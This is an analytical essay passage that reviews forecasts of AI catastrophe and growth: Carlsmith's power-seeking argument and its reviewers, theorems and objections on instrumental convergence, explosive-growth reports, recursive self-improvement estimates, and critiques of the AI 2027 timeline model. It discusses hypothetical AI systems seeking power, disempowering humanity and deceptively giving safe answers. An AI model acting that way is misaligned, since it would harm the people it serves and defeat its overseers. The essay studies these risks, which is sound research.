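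Part of the problem is that later premises should often become much more likely once earlier ones have come true. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is generally incompetent. An incompetent world has a 90 per cent chance of failing at each of two safety tasks, and a competent one has a 10 per cent chance. Each failure has a 50 per cent chance overall, but a first failure is strong evidence that the world is incompetent, and raises the chance of the second to 82 per cent. The chance of both failures is therefore 41 per cent, not the 25 per cent that a careless forecaster would get by multiplying the two 50 per cent chances.

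Carlsmith had warned about this bias himself. He added an appendix with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5 per cent, and one that estimated the probability of things going well. But he tried to keep his numbers consistent across the versions, so the agreement between them isn't independent evidence.

Soares also objected that in the positive version humanity survives if any one premise turns out well, which makes survival look easy to a cautious person. He suggested an argument in which survival requires all of 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, humanity's chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Lifland similarly wanted the report to cover how humanity could reach a state where catastrophe was very unlikely, as well as how it might avoid one.

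In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith agreed that you should multiply probabilities when a claim requires many things to happen. His example was a prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thought the skill was in dividing an argument at the right places, and saw no obvious reason why the date of advanced AI should be closely connected with how hard it is to align. He also thought people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions because, for example, a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem.

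The forecasts give a rough idea of how large the bias is. Soares got 77 per cent with three premises and 69 per cent when he quickly tried six. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44 per cent, well below the 65 per cent he gave overall. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2 per cent, a fifth of their overall figure, but medians can differ in this way even if no forecaster makes a mistake. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 100 and 10 per cent, another gives them 10 and 100, and a third gives 10 to both. The median for each premise is 10 per cent, and these multiply to 1 per cent, but the three overall answers are 10, 10 and 1 per cent, so their median is 10 per cent.

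Even a fivefold correction is small compared with the differences between the reviewers. Soares was probably right that the method lowers people's estimates, but he also said the gap between 5 and 77 per cent was too large to explain without real disagreements about AI.

In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc discusses a later version of the argument with only two premises: that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that they will destroy humanity if they do. This version requires multiplying fewer probabilities, but its second premise has to cover nearly everything Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about.

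### Would advanced AI seek power?

Carlsmith treated instrumental convergence as a claim about how real systems would behave, not something true by definition. He mentioned an OpenAI experiment in which programs trained to play hide and seek learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps, although they got no direct reward for doing so. He answered the objection that most people don't seem very power-hungry by saying that getting power is usually too hard to be worth the effort. Most people would cross the street for a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company. He nonetheless listed this part of the argument among those where his concepts were most likely to mislead.

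In his review, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel wrote that a key support for premise 3 was the claim that taking power would be the best course for the vast majority of possible objectives. He was sceptical of the claim in that form, and thought it might well be easy in practice to train systems not to seek power.

Thorstad, whose review had asked for more positive argument on this point, has developed the objection furthest, first in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and then in a revised one, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026). In the revised paper, he accepts that money would help with many of his goals, but says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support Carlsmith's conclusion, many kinds of AI system would have to want power so much that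 they would accept the permanent disempowerment of humanity to get it, which is a stronger condition than power being useful to them.

Thorstad also says that "misaligned" covers too much. A system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it isn't dangerous. This is a good objection to many arguments about AI risk, but it is weaker against Carlsmith's, because premise 3 counts only systems that would seek power in unintended ways. Carlsmith would find it harder to explain why he gives the premise a 40 per cent chance rather than 4 per cent. His reasons for worry are sensible, but they don't very strongly favour one number over the other.

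Some of Thorstad's evidence comes from language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the old stories in which a machine causes disaster by taking an instruction too literally. It is weaker evidence about how a system with real power would act, since a deceptive system would give the same answer.

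Other researchers have tried to prove that AI will tend to seek power. Thorstad focuses on a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a much simplified version, an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. Across all the ways of assigning four different values to these outcomes, the best outcome requires staying on in three-quarters of cases. If staying on gave the agent 99 outcomes to choose from, the share would be 99 per cent.

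Thorstad replies that training doesn't shuffle values. A decent person is unlikely to attack an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help her. He also imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by the same counting argument most agents will choose to go there. Either developers can make AI safe by adding a Dreamland, or counting outcomes is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

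This is persuasive about the theorem, but training could still produce power-seeking for some other reason, for example by rewarding systems that win resources.

Philosophers have also examined the idea without assuming a particular kind of training. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with random desires would tend to leave less to chance and to protect their desires. According to Thorstad, Gallow doesn't think this shows they would seek power in any worrying sense, and points out that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that these arguments first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

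Tarsney, who had put the probability of Carlsmith's scenario at 3.5 per cent, later defended part of the idea that AI agents would seek power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he assumes that we know nothing about what an agent wants, except that it will choose whatever gives it the best expected result. He concludes that power is useful to such agents in general, but that we often can't say which of two options gives more power without knowing their goals. For example, a laboratory may give more power to an agent that wants to find a cure, and a newspaper may give more to one that wants to win an election. An agent's choices are easier to predict when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is the situation that matters for Carlsmith's fifth premise.

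Tarsney's result supports Carlsmith only if training fails to remove the tendency to seek power, and Tarsney says it is unclear whether removing it will be hard. Experiments on trained systems would help more with that question than another theorem about random goals.

### Did the reviewers divide by discipline?

A reviewer's field does little to predict their estimate. The four academic philosophers gave estimates ranging from 12 per cent to 0.00002 per cent. Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers, who had technical backgrounds in computing, gave estimates from 9 per cent to less than 0.001 per cent. If machine learning specialists had seen an obvious mistake that philosophers missed, the specialists' estimates should have been closer together.

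The reviewers' earlier opinions explain their estimates somewhat better. Soares and Kokotajlo were already known for their pessimism about AI, and they gave the two highest estimates. But Garfinkel and Aschenbrenner had also worked on existential risk, and both gave estimates of 0.5 per cent or less, so interest in the subject doesn't fully explain who was worried. The three most pessimistic reviewers also had little confidence that people would recover from a serious failure, and all gave premise 5, or a broader version of it, a probability of at least 80 per cent.

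Open Philanthropy chose the reviewers, so we can't infer from their reviews what philosophers or computer scientists in general believe. Carlsmith acknowledged a related problem in the report, which is that the people he talked to most about AI risk were friends and colleagues heavily selected for being worried about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought sceptical and concerned forecasters together to study this kind of disagreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the two groups would mostly look to different evidence when deciding whether to change their minds. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about alignment, while the sceptics' were more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking. The groups disagreed less about AI risk over longer periods, which suggests that they disagree partly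 about how soon the danger will come.

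## What did economists make of the reports on explosive growth?

In her timelines report, Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. She thought it was about as likely as not to arrive by 2050. If economists had strong reasons to expect growth of about 3 per cent a year until 2100, her forecast would have to be wrong. Her Open Philanthropy colleagues David Roodman and Tom Davidson examined whether economic history and theory rule out such fast growth.

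Both men came to the question from other subjects. The Org's *David Roodman* gives his degree as mathematics, from Harvard, and Lawfare's *Tom Davidson* gives Davidson's as a master's in physics and philosophy, from Oxford. Roodman had nonetheless spent 11 years at the Center for Global Development, a think tank, and had a high reputation for checking other people's statistics. Karnofsky called him "the gold standard for in-depth quantitative research", according to Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *If the US put fewer people in prison, would crime go up?*

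### A curve that reaches infinity

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are rough. He got the first, $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, by multiplying an estimated 4 million people by a bare subsistence income of $400 each. By 2019 the total was $73.6 trillion in the same dollars. The world economy tended to grow faster as it got larger.

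A short equation describes this pattern:

dY/dt = aY^(1+B)

Y is output, a sets the general pace, and B says how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate, which is aY^B. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes, and output grows exponentially. If B is above zero, the growth rate rises with output, and output becomes infinite at a definite time:

t = 1/(aB·Y0^B)

Y0 is initial output. In an invented example with Y0 = 1, a = 0.02 and B = 0.5, that time is 1/(0.02 × 0.5 × 1), or 100 years.

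| Year | Output | Growth rate at that moment | Output with steady 2% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 |
| 90 | 100 | 20% | 5.9 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 7.1 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 7.2 |

For the first few decades, someone living in this economy would have trouble telling it from one with steady growth. Nearly all the acceleration comes in the last ten years.

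Roodman added random shocks to an equation of this kind, to allow for events such as the Black Death, and fitted it to the historical data. He then simulated thousands of possible futures from 2019. In the median simulation, output became infinite in 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either side.

He didn't believe this would happen, since no economy can produce an infinite amount of anything. He compared the projection to a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, who fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, evidently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

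Roodman's equation describes the past well but leads to an impossible future, so something it leaves out must eventually matter. One omission he suggested is the years that inventions take to spread. The equation treats each new idea as adopted everywhere at once, and including the delay is enough to keep output finite. Another is natural resources. When he added them to a larger model, output shot up, used up the resources and then collapsed. He concluded that the long-run pattern is unstable, so output could rise or fall very sharply, and that the date of 2047 shouldn't be taken literally.

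The equation doesn't fit recent history very well either. When Roodman fitted it to data only up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Growth in the rest of the nineteenth century was also unusually fast compared with the equation's predictions. Since 1990 it has been slower and steadier than the equation implies. This may be a pause like earlier ones, or the old pattern may have ended.

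### Why would growth speed up?

Roodman explained the acceleration with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills would double output on its own, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation can therefore invest four times as much, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output ninefold, to 36.

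Technology has this effect because any number of people can use an idea at once. Each farm needs its own plough, but the plough only has to be invented once. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids the explosion by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Later economists, notably Paul Romer, built models in which the economy funds its own research, which is more realistic but brings the instability back.

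Davidson (2021) used this reasoning in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* to explain the long acceleration in growth and its end. For most of history, more ideas led to more output, which fed more people, who had more ideas. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew wealthier, so extra output no longer produced extra researchers. Output per person in the leading economies has since grown steadily at about 2 per cent a year.

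AI could restore the loop. If AI systems can do research and other work as well as people can, a richer economy can pay for more of them, and they will produce more ideas. Davidson also found that many growth models designed for the modern period predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers well enough, because output can then be spent on more of every input.

He concluded that growth of over 30 per cent a year by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was highly plausible too. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for 80 years, yet growth in the leading economies has only stayed constant, because each further improvement takes more work. If population growth slows and AI doesn't replace the missing researchers, economic growth will probably slow.

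The economists in the available survey were much less open to an acceleration. All of them thought there was a 90 per cent chance that output per person would grow by less than 5 per cent a year on average until 2100. Davidson pointed out that the organisers had shown them data only for the twentieth century and hadn't asked about advanced AI. The economists also rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10, where 5 meant having studied the subject without specialising in it. These are fair criticisms, but the economists might still have given a low probability if asked more suitable questions.

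### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy published outside reviews of Davidson's report, along with his replies. The academic economists who commented on it or reviewed drafts included Benjamin Jones, Charles Jones, Dietrich Vollrath, Paul Gaggl, Anton Korinek and Jakub Growiec.

Benjamin Jones, of Northwestern University, was an especially relevant choice because he had already written a paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones on when automation would make growth accelerate. He praised Davidson's report as balanced and clear, particularly on the feedback loops, and accepted that growth had sped up enormously since the nineteenth century. But he thought 30 per cent growth was very unlikely.

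Jones first objected to Davidson's use of history. Davidson had noted that world growth rose from about 0.03 per cent a year in 5000 BCE to 0.3 per cent in 1400 and 3 per cent soon after 1900, which makes another tenfold rise look less strange. Jones replied that the data from before the nineteenth century are poor and the ratios depend heavily on them. If ancient growth was zero for long periods, then it rose by an infinite factor to reach 3 per cent, and by the same logic we should expect infinite growth next. He thought the past showed only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. It is also unclear whether growth sped up gradually or jumped in the nineteenth century, and which model is right depends partly on the answer.

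Davidson agreed that the ratio was sensitive to the ancient figures, and said he was therefore less inclined to rely on it. But he imagined an economist in 1600 using Jones's argument to wrongly dismiss growth of 3 per cent because growth had never risen by more than 0.3 points. His reply shows that we shouldn't rule out growth of 30 per cent just because it is unprecedented, but gives no positive reason to expect it.

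Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. As people get better at producing some things, they spend a growing share of their money on what is still slow and expensive, such as medical care or getting across town. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them wouldn't get anyone to work faster. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with a single machine, but this hardly affects American economic growth because corn has become so cheap. Agriculture has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent. Computing power per dollar has improved by more than 30 per cent a year for decades, yet growth in the wider economy hasn't accelerated.

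Another reviewer put the point in terms of demand, arguing that growth depends on how many products AI improves. The economy can grow by 10 per cent a year if productivity rises that fast in every product. But if productivity doubles every year in one product and never improves in another, overall growth will eventually fall towards zero.

Research has bottlenecks too. Jones noted that theories need testing, so an AI system that required a larger particle accelerator would have to wait for someone to build it. He also expected doctors, pilots and government workers to resist losing their jobs, and owners of existing equipment to resist changes that would make it worthless.

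Davidson answered that AI could provide expert medicine, law, teaching and engineering advice without much new infrastructure. Some people already spend over $1 million a year, about 100 times average world income, so output could rise a long way before anyone needed to invent new kinds of product. A 100-fold rise would take about 18 years at 30 per cent annual growth. Jones said this was an argument about poor countries catching up, which depends on overcoming problems such as corruption and civil conflict that AI wouldn't obviously solve. On political resistance, Davidson thought that if one region allowed full automation, it would outgrow the rest of the world and other regions would probably copy it.

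They also disagreed about a number. Jones said that if AI made half of all economic tasks infinitely productive, income per person would rise by only 50 per cent. Davidson calculated that output would quadruple. His formula, if the amount of the other tasks stays the same, is:

rise in output = (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of tasks that AI doesn't improve, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily people can make do with more of one thing and less of another. Davidson set σ to 2/3, which he understood to be a standard value. The same formula gives Jones's result only if σ is about 0.37. An economy growing by 30 per cent a year would use up Jones's gain in about 18 months and Davidson's in just over five years.

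Neither amounts to decades of explosive growth, but the result depends heavily on the share of tasks AI affects. If AI made 90 per cent of tasks infinitely productive, output would rise about fourfold with the lower value of σ and a hundredfold with Davidson's.

Jones and Davidson ended the exchange closer than their headline views suggest. Jones said that a limited period of rapid growth, such as a decade, seemed more plausible than a sustained one. Davidson agreed that 30 per cent growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts. He also credited Korinek with highlighting, in his review, that the total might include goods consumed by AI systems and robots. Davidson thought this consumption could keep growing at that rate for longer than human consumption.

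In a later forum comment, Davidson acknowledged that Jones and another reviewer gave explosive growth much lower probabilities than he did, but he thought a critic had made their reviews sound more negative than they were. He was right about the reviewers' tone and how seriously they took the report, but they disagreed with him on its central question.

### Why don't the two sides converge?

The range of opinion was still enormous in 2026, when Cotra's interviewer at 80,000 Hours said that some thoughtful people expected AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth and others expected growth to peak at 1,000 per cent or more.

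Cotra thinks each side relies on a simple reading of history. People who expect slow change look at the last 150 years, when electricity, television and computers arrived and growth in the leading economies stayed at about 2 per cent. They think new technology keeps growth from falling. The economist Matt Clancy takes this position in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with Tamay Besiroglu. He agrees that AI could be transformative but says earlier technological revolutions are hard to find on a chart of economic growth. People who expect fast change look at the last 10,000 years and see that the growth rate has already multiplied many times over.

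Each side also has a reason to discount the other's arguments. Sceptics of rapid growth have seen many people predict that a new technology would transform the economy, but growth didn't speed up, so they distrust a detailed story about robots building robots even when they can't find the mistake in it. People on the other side have heard many vague claims about bottlenecks. When they look into a particular bottleneck, they often find that it might bring growth down from 1,000 per cent but wouldn't hold it at 2 or even 10 per cent. Cotra says she leans towards the faster view and may not be giving a balanced account.

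Cotra's explanation probably describes a lot of public argument about AI, but it fits the exchange between Jones and Davidson less well. Jones had a theory of why growth would stay slow, and both men conceded some points when they discussed particular assumptions. Cotra says there hasn't been much dialogue of this kind.

People also mean different things by the same words. Cotra was on a panel of about ten people where a moderator asked whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030. Seven or eight said yes, but eight also expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they said we more or less had AGI already. You can't infer much about someone's economic views from their forecast of AGI if they have such a mild version in mind.

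### From the whole economy to AI software

Davidson's later work focused on a smaller loop, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. His 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. He guessed that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, and his model's central estimate was about four years. In the model, AI sped up research on chips and algorithms as it took over more tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Tom Davidson on how quickly AI could transform the world* highlighted another of the model's predictions, that AI capabilities would probably improve a thousandfold in a single year at some point within 15 years.

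At Forethought in 2025, Davidson and Daniel Eth asked whether this could happen through software alone. In a "software intelligence explosion", AI systems would find better algorithms, which would make the systems better at research, and progress would accelerate even if no more chips were made. Davidson told Pethokoukis, in *Acceleration though AI-automated R&D*, that "you don't have to do anything at all in the physical world".

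This avoids many of Jones's obstacles, such as having to replace the airports or persuade the doctors, because the change takes place inside a few companies. But those companies still have to run experiments on a limited number of computers.

Davidson's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, also from 2025, adds two slower loops to the software one. In the first, AI systems also improve the design of chips. In the second, they run the whole process of making chips, including the factories, the machines that equip them and the supply of raw materials. Only the second comes close to the loop in Davidson's 2021 report, where extra output pays for more AI workers of every kind. Cotra recommends the piece because people say much more about software than about how hard it would be to automate the rest.

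### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), a group of nine made up mostly of academic economists, tried to measure the software loop in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, released in July and revised in September. They looked for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any more human researchers or computing power. They pointed out that automating all of AI research wouldn't be enough to cause this, because even a fully automated laboratory will slow down if the difficulty of finding improvements rises quickly enough.

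Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

The return to research compares how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Algorithms have improved roughly threefold each year and research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the economists set the return at 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. They estimated the effect of better algorithms on capability at about 6.5, so a threefold improvement adds about seven points to the index.

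The middle number is the hardest to measure. For algorithms to keep tripling every year without more people or chips, those seven points must triple research effort, so each point would have to add about 15 per cent. For comparison, one point separates Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

To see how close reality is, the economists used a survey in which Anthropic staff said AI had made them four times as productive. Capability had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable help. That works out at about 9 per cent a point, so seven points would not quite double research effort. The three numbers multiply to:

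1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

On this estimate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker than estimated, but they also think the loop has been getting stronger.

The inputs are uncertain enough to change the answer. The paper lists another estimate of algorithmic progress, from Epoch AI, of tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, this would raise the product to about 1.2, and the acceleration would already have begun. But technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With a doubling of productivity, the product is 0.28 at the original rate of algorithmic progress and about 0.6 at the tenfold rate. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had risen a hundredfold in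 six months, so research effort has probably grown faster lately, which would lower all these results.

In July, two co-authors wrote for METR (2026) that the calibration was "very loose" and a first draft. They said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

In this work, Jones's bottlenecks also arise within AI research itself. Suppose training a model requires two steps that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that step free, the total cost only halves. Some algorithms also have a natural limit. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast. Progress would speed up only until the other parts became the constraint. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, formalise the complaint that AI takes only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that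 helps pick apples.

Computing power may be another limit. Some recent evidence suggests that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs. If so, an automated laboratory could discover excellent methods but have to wait for more chips before benefiting much from them. Phil Trammell, one of the nine authors, argued in a separate report in July 2026 that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could also cause delays after automation.

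Even an acceleration in AI software might not cause explosive economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI might improve very quickly at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but slowly at messier work. The researchers cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

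### Did economists take up the question?

Economists had been working on parts of the question before Open Philanthropy became interested in it. Roodman drew on Michael Kremer's 1993 study of a million years of population growth, and Aghion, Jones and Jones published their paper in 2017. The generalists connected this work to a forecast of when AI would arrive. They also asked for probabilities, but Jones, who had helped develop the theory, declined to give any.

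At first, most follow-up came from people close to the original authors. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu set out to extend Davidson's analysis in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), with funding from Open Philanthropy. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a response from the think tank FAI, called both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods. In *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, an interview for the podcast Hear This Idea, Besiroglu was asked why academic economists weren't more interested if explosive growth was so plausible.

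More economists are interested now. Korinek and Trammell, who had both reviewed drafts of Davidson's 2021 report, have written a survey of the economics of transformative AI, due to appear in the *Annual Review of Economics*. In April 2026 Korinek, Davidson, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden released a working paper on when automating AI research would produce explosive growth. It gives a general way to combine the software loop with the slower loops that run through the economy, such as higher revenue paying for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues build on that paper and name Davidson's 2023 report, alongside the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones, as a foundation of the field.

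This is better evidence of influence than a polite review, because specialists don't usually build on work they consider incompetent. It doesn't show that economists in general have changed their minds, because the group is small and several of its members have worked with Davidson or at research organisations that study advanced AI. METR, for example, helped fund the 2026 paper and employs two of its authors.

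Davidson had asked whether growth could exceed 30 per cent by 2100, which nobody can check for a long time. The specialists have since asked how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, which AI companies could measure this year. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems that do research, which outsiders don't currently know. They also suggest cheap ways to collect other figures, such as asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers and the same number of chips.

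## What did outside critics find in the AI 2027 forecast?

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent before the end of 2027. The plot depends on the same software loop that economists tried to measure a year later. The AI systems then automate the economy in a year or two, and whether they kill everyone depends on what governments do.

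Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI 2027 group, had written an earlier forecast called *What 2026 Looks Like*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, someone who didn't know when that forecast was written could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. This praise comes from a colleague, since Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also wrote the text of the AI 2027 story. After the earlier forecast, OpenAI hired Kokotajlo for its policy team, and he left in a public split in mid-2024. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, worked on the dates in AI 2027. He and Kokotajlo had both reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI.

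Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website within weeks. None of the authors thought 2027 was the median date for superintelligence, but they considered it plausible and published five research supplements to explain why. Critics focused on the timelines supplement.

### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". This is a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. Three professional forecasters from FutureSearch supplied their own estimates.

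The simpler method extends a trend in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three and a half months since 2024. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on a doubling time of four and a half months.

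Jurkovic and Lifland then guessed what time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic said a month and a half of working time, while Lifland said ten years because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real work of the same length. They made small adjustments for cost and for unreleased models, and a large one for AI speeding up its own development.

The other method, which Lifland preferred, starts with RE-Bench, a set of machine learning engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters estimated when AI would match the best human score, then how long it would take to go from there to a superhuman coder. They divided that second period into steps and gave a median estimate for each, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

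| Step | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Much larger codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions, no tests supplied | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they hadn't thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

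Most of these numbers are guesses. For the step to vague instructions, Lifland made up three ranges and asked OpenAI's o3-mini to combine them. The result was 0.8 to 45 months, which seemed roughly right to him. *Comments on AI 2027*, another outside critique, objects that this kind of forecast has a poor record, because people keep discovering new gaps once AI has crossed the ones they knew about.

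Extending the trend gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The method with gaps gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After they allowed for influences outside the models, their overall medians were 2030, 2028 and 2033 respectively. FutureSearch explained in *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* that it had added about a year because governments might intervene and AI companies might stumble or have other priorities.

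### Forty-five months to infinity

If a horizon doubles every four and a half months, it grows exponentially. Lifland and Jurkovic gave this about an even chance (45 and 50 per cent), but they gave nearly as much weight (45 and 40 per cent) to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. They assumed that each would take 10 per cent less, so the first takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. The time needed for n doublings is:

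4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The table compares the two kinds of growth without the other adjustments and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Doublings | Steady growth | Superexponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
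| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

If growth is superexponential, a starting point 60 billion times lower delays the result by only eight months, whereas under steady growth the timing depends heavily on where AI is now and how far it has to go.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, a computational physicist, drew attention to this in June 2025 in titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. The original write-up described the curve in words and never printed its equation, so titotal worked it out:

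H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

H₀ is the starting horizon, T₀ is the first doubling time, and α is the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last. When t reaches T₀/α, the expression in brackets is zero and the horizon is infinite. titotal calculated the horizon for 2030, which is after that point, and got a negative number with an imaginary part. titotal accepted that the curve may still be a reasonable approximation over a shorter period, but it needs a good justification.

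A Reddit user tested the forecast's code by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The median forecast moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026. Lifland replied that anyone who starts from a much shorter horizon should also consider superexponential growth less likely at that horizon. That is sensible, but the code didn't make this adjustment. It also used the same 10 per cent figure in every simulation, although few numbers affected the result more.

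### Why that curve?

Lifland and Jurkovic's best argument was that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks, because someone who can manage a long project has already learned most of what a longer one requires. titotal doubted that this applied to language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long projects. Lifland and Jurkovic also mentioned the recent speed-up in METR's data, but that speed-up was based on only a few models, and METR itself had warned that it might be a one-off.

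In a later exchange, titotal pointed out that under this curve, the horizon would grow from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what would cause the jump, since neither computing power nor training data would change much in that time. The authors answered that tasks of these lengths require nearly the same skills, so a system that learns to do one will soon be able to do the other.

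titotal also tested how much can be learned from METR's 11 data points by fitting two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers. Both curves matched the past closely, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. With other choices about which data to trust, titotal produced six curves that put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. This is the strongest part of the critique, because it doesn't depend on the AI 2027 authors having made a mistake. They said they agreed with it and that it would have suited their own blog.

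### Mistakes in the code and the graph

Even the "exponential" option in the model was superexponential, because the code made AI speed up its own development in every simulation. When titotal ran this part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, but Jurkovic's own estimate of the help from AI tools was 3 to 30 per cent. With the speed-ups included, the median superexponential curve didn't match METR's past data at all, and the exponential one matched only loosely.

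The cause turned out to be a bug. Suppose AI makes research go 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it go 8.5 times as fast. The authors meant the extra speed, 0.1 today and 7.5 at the end, to grow exponentially. Halfway there, measured in progress, research should go 1.87 times as fast:

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87

The code applied exponential growth to the whole multiplier instead:

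1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06

This moved the forecast date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier. titotal had noticed the symptom and attributed it to an unjustified equation, and the authors later traced it to the missing subtraction. An AI specialist might not have noticed the bug any sooner, since the check that exposed it is routine for people who build computer simulations of any kind.

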